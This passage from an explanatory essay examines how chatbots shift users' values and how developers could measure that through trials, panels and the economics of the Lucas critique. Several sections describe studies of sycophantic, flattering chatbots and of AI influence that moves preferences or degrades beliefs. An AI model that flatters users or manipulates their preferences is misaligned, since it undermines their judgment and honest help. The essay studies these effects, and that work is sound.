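A developer with both figures knows that its model moves support by 12 percentage points, and that it can't settle the question by pointing to a majority. It has two values of the function that links measured values to behaviour. A third group with a moderately cautious model would show whether support changes steadily between them. The groups need to be fairly large. With 1,000 people in each, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 4 points. With 100 in each, it is about 14, so the difference could be due to chance.

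Dropout can produce the same figures even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people in each group support the principle throughout, but 231 of the supporters in the permissive group dislike their model and leave. Of the 769 who remain, 369 (48 per cent) support the principle. The developer therefore has to survey everyone it assigned to a model, including those who stopped using it.

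The two versions should also differ only in caution. A developer who doesn't check this might mistake the effect of longer or less accurate answers for an effect of caution. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar check with 297 people before their month-long trial of warm and cold models. They found that their adjustment changed how strongly the model sought a relationship but barely affected the coherence of its answers.

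Developers can run trials of this kind on their own products. Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Some received personal topics, some received impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own. People's preferences shifted from discussing personal matters with humans towards discussing them with an AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The trial varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not the model's principles. Still, it suggests that a model's effect on people's preferences can depend on what they use it for, so a developer should report results by type of use as well as on average.

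A comparison between users also misses whatever affects both groups. If permissive chatbots became normal, ideas about acceptable risk might change even among people who had never used one. Economists' comparisons of American states have the same limit. A developer could randomise whole cities instead of individuals to capture some of the influence people have on each other, but there are far fewer cities than users, so the estimates would be less precise.

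*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a quicker design. Each of 500 American adults described a personal problem and discussed it in three exchanges each with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, under labels that hid which was which. They then chose the one they wanted to continue with. Because everyone had just tried all three, the choice probably depends less on the style they were used to. But such short conversations measure first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that these poorly predict how engaging people find a model after a month.

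### People who hardly use AI

A group with little exposure to AI would help show what people want before any model has influenced them. More than a billion people now use AI, so such groups are shrinking, and the people left in them are unusual. They may be older, have jobs where AI isn't much use, or object to AI. Even they read text written by AI and talk to people who use it.

Shi and colleagues provide evidence that people who choose AI judge it differently. In two shorter experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. People who wanted the AI rated it clearly above the human partners. Those who wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as a human on most measures, although an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathic for both groups. A gap between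 users and non-users may therefore reflect who chose to use AI.

A developer could avoid this problem by paying randomly chosen users to stop using its AI for a month. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar experiment from before the 2018 American election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. People who depend on the AI for work would probably refuse, so the sample would lack the heaviest users. A month without it also wouldn't restore the values people had before they started using it.

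Kirk and colleagues used a milder version when they compared their daily users with people who had only one conversation. The second group had little exposure to the trial's model but may have had more exposure to other AI. In the main trial, which drew on the same pool of people, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

### Asking the same people after each release

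Surveying the same people before and after each new model prevents the developer from mistaking a change in who its users are for a change in their values, but keeping those people in the panel is difficult. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89 per cent of participants completed the four weeks. If a panel lost 11 per cent of its members with each release, about half would be left after six releases, and they might be the ones who liked the models best.

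Events other than a new model's release can change people's minds between two surveys. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in data that a model causes from shifts that would have happened anyway. To separate them, the developer can keep some randomly chosen users on the old model for a while. Suppose support for a principle falls from 60 to 50 per cent among people who receive the new model, and from 60 to 57 per cent among those who keep the old one. The release then accounts for 7 points of the fall, and something else, such as a news story, accounts for the other 3. This method makes some users wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes.

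The questions have to stay the same too. The researchers who studied flattering chatbots first asked people about "an AI chatbot" in general, and later about the one they had been given. They left the first answer out of one of their analyses because the two questions did not measure the same thing.

The interviewer can also affect the answers. Rahman and colleagues found that a neutral conversation with an AI briefly shifted people's value priorities, and they warn that this affects systems that use a language model to ask people about their values. A developer that interviews people through a chatbot could give some of them the same questions on a plain form a day later and compare the answers.

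In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare trials with records of ordinary use and with simulated users. Trials can isolate the effect of a particular behaviour, but they usually last only weeks, and people may act differently when they know researchers are recording them. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but they rarely show what caused a change, and private companies hold most of them. Simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they can't reveal reactions absent from the data behind the simulation, so they are a poor way to predict how people will respond to a model nobody has used.

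### Smaller changes

If a developer can't measure people's responses in advance, it can at least change the model gradually. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out the error that comes from ignoring the effect of predictions on outcomes. If an outcome rises by *α* for each unit by which the prediction rises, and the developer scores errors by their squares, then

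extra error under the new model = *α*² × average squared difference between new and old predictions

Doubling the size of the change therefore quadruples the extra error. The three researchers recommend keeping each update close to the model that was in use when the data were collected, and gathering new data at each step.

Small changes have small effects, which are hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 12-point difference in the invented example, the developer needs about 270 people in each group. If it splits the change into ten equal steps of 1.2 points, it needs about 27,000 in each group at every step. Large developers have enough users for this. They also have to add up the steps, because a long series of modest changes in one direction can take people into a new regime, as Leeper and Zha found for monetary policy.

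Repeated measurement also passes sampling errors on. If one survey happens to overstate the demand for caution, the next model will be too cautious, and users' reactions to it will affect the next survey. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how such errors accumulate. In the simplest case, where a share *g* of any change in one model carries over to the next, the variance of the error after many rounds is

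variance from one survey / (1 − *g*²)

If *g* is 0.5, the typical error is about 15 per cent larger than for a single survey. If *g* is 0.9, it is more than twice as large, so a developer that computed its margin of error the usual way would be far too confident. Li and colleagues propose estimating *g* by trying slightly different policies at the same time, as a firm might try different prices in different local markets.

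### When the developer has not randomised

Many developers will have only records from a model that treated similar people alike. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show why such records may be useless for this purpose. Suppose that a borrower's risk of default follows

outcome = *x* + 0.5 × prediction

where *x* measures the borrower's debts, and that the lender's model always predicts 2*x*. Every outcome then equals 2*x*. The records fit this equation perfectly, but they fit "outcome = 2*x*" equally well, with no effect of the prediction at all. If a new model predicts *x* instead, the first equation gives 1.5*x* and the second still gives 2*x*. More data of the same kind cannot show which is right.

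Three circumstances make the effect measurable. First, the predictions may contain randomness, such as noise a company adds to protect privacy. Second, they may depend on *x* in a more complicated way than the outcome would without them. If the lender predicts *x*² and debts themselves have a straight-line effect, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. Third, the predictions may fall into categories, so that people just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but receive different treatment. For example, a developer that gave a stricter chatbot to users under 18 could compare users just under and just over 18.

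The second and third methods also require the person's characteristics and the prediction to have separate effects that add up. All three methods work only if the company recorded its prediction for each person. In tests that added artificial effects to census data, using the recorded predictions made forecasts for a new model worse when none of the three circumstances applied. For a chatbot, the developer would first have to reduce the model's behaviour to a few measurable traits, such as caution or warmth.

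### Telling people how their answers will count

Lucas thought economists could predict responses to a policy only if people understood it. A developer likewise has reason to tell people how it will use their answers, because otherwise they will guess, and the developer won't know what they guessed. However, people who know how their answers will be used can exploit that knowledge.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that with existing methods, a single person out of *k* who answers strategically can make the resulting model substantially worse for the group. They also find that any method which gives nobody a reason to misreport must perform *k* times worse than the best possible policy. As a compromise, they use a cautious form of the median. It removes most of the incentive to exaggerate and approaches the best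 policy as the numbers of people and answers grow, provided the data cover enough kinds of response.

A developer can measure how much this matters by explaining the rule to a random half of the participants. If both halves answer alike, openness does little harm. If they differ, the informed half may be answering strategically or thinking harder about what would be good for others, and the developer would need follow-up questions to tell which. Keeping the rule secret would help only for a while, since people can work it out from how the model changes after each survey.

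### Values beneath preferences

The counterpart of economists' deep parameters would be a set of stable values that explain people's changing preferences about chatbots. Kanwal and Tran offer some hope, citing research in which abstract values such as security and benevolence persist while surface preferences vary widely. After a year with a permissive model, someone might value safety just as much but no longer believe that the chatbot's questions make anyone safer, so their support for the principle would fall.

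To use such values, a developer's models would have to infer them from people's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta did this. The researchers showed each model a series of choices by an invented user who always preferred, for example, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. Harm avoidance and formality explained these choices equally well. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

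On average, the models followed the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Telling them explicitly to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33 per cent. The rate also varied by value, and was 51 per cent for tradition and 42 for universalism.

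The examples do not show which explanation is correct, since a real user might care about formality. The result therefore shows a strong tendency to rely on style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always reasonable. They tested what they call a worst case, in which the value and the style coincided perfectly, and they gave models the choices as examples in a prompt rather than training them on the choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not describe current ones. When told which values the options expressed, the models matched them accurately, which suggests that their difficulty was in inferring the value from the choices.

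Better preference data would help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that if a formal tone occurs only in answers about work, nobody can tell whether people like the tone or the topic. A developer can break the link by generating answers with every combination of traits, such as cautious and casual as well as cautious and formal. It can also assign questions to people at random, so that the people who judge medical answers are not mostly doctors. The drawback is that people then judge answers to questions they would never have asked.

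To predict support for a principle, the developer would need to know what people will believe about chatbots after using the new model, even if it had measured their values perfectly. Lucas similarly needed to know how households would revise their forecasts.

### Fixing principles or limiting influence

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying much less on observed preferences, because people react to the conclusions researchers draw from observing them, and a model's earlier answers may influence how people judge later ones. People also break rules they accept. Most agree that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet many choose otherwise when there are many options. The paper recommends stating such rules in advance and building them into the method. A developer that knows someone prefers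 A to B and B to C can then record a preference for A over C without asking.

The main illustration compares two ways of choosing words when an older language model, GPT2-XL, generates text. One method scored higher on fixed criteria, coherence and variety, while the other scored higher on resemblance to human writing. Human judges found the text from the first method more coherent 66 per cent of the time. This is evidence that imitating people does not always produce what people like, but it is an odd argument against observation, since it relies on observing what the judges preferred.

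Fixed principles do not change with users' habits, which protects against the loop in which a model's influence comes back as survey results. But consistency rules don't determine how cautious a chatbot should be. Someone has to choose the principles that do, and if they choose by public agreement, the result again depends on the model, with 60 per cent agreement under one and 48 under the other. Rodemann and colleagues still accept adjusting a model after release in response to what people observe, and describe their position as a middle ground.

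Kanwal and Tran instead accept that AI will influence preferences and propose to regulate how. In *Constructive Alignment*, a developer would pursue people's estimated well-being within limits. The AI should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, lead them somewhere they would later regret, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. It should also not change preferences too much or too fast, which they express as

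distance between preferences with this AI and preferences under a baseline ≤ limit

at every step, with a second limit on the total over time.

The choice of baseline can decide which model breaks a limit. Suppose a model may shift support by at most 5 percentage points from the baseline, and the permissive model leaves support 12 points lower than the cautious one does. Whichever model is the baseline, the other breaks the limit. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits, and how to treat people who influence each other. They also note that a baseline of no intervention would protect harmful existing preferences, such as those behind addiction or discrimination. A developer that adopted their proposal would still need randomised trials to check whether it was within the limits.

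### How far the comparison with economics holds

Lucas could calculate households' responses from Muth's formula, but no accepted theory lets us calculate how values will respond. Rahman and colleagues found a brief shift and Teng and colleagues found a lasting one, and nobody can yet predict which kind a new model will cause. We therefore can't infer much about warm and cold models from a trial of cautious and permissive ones.

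A country usually has one central bank, but several AI developers change their models at the same time, often for the same users. Suppose the people in the invented trial did half their chatting with other companies' models, and that each model's influence is proportional to its use. If every company became permissive, support would fall by 24 points instead of 12. No developer can test that alone, and its own results may go out of date when a competitor releases a new model.

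Some changes in values are also welcome. Economists usually avoid this complication by assuming that tastes are fixed. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute between people who see benefits in the effects of predictions and people who want to counteract those effects. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both positions unsatisfactory, because the first can let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. In the invented example, people with the permissive model may have learned that the information was less dangerous than they thought, or they may have stopped noticing the danger. The developer could test which happened by asking both groups factual questions about the risks, but facts alone do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

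AI developers can run experiments more easily than economists can. McKay and Wolf had only two kinds of policy surprise to work with, but a developer could prepare twenty versions of a model and assign them at random on the same day. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that companies may hesitate to randomise because it can harm users or make a service less valuable, and people in such a trial should know they are taking part. Long-term effects are harder to measure. Someone who starts using chatbots at 15 may have used dozens of models by 30, and no trial of a single version can last long enough to measure their combined effect.
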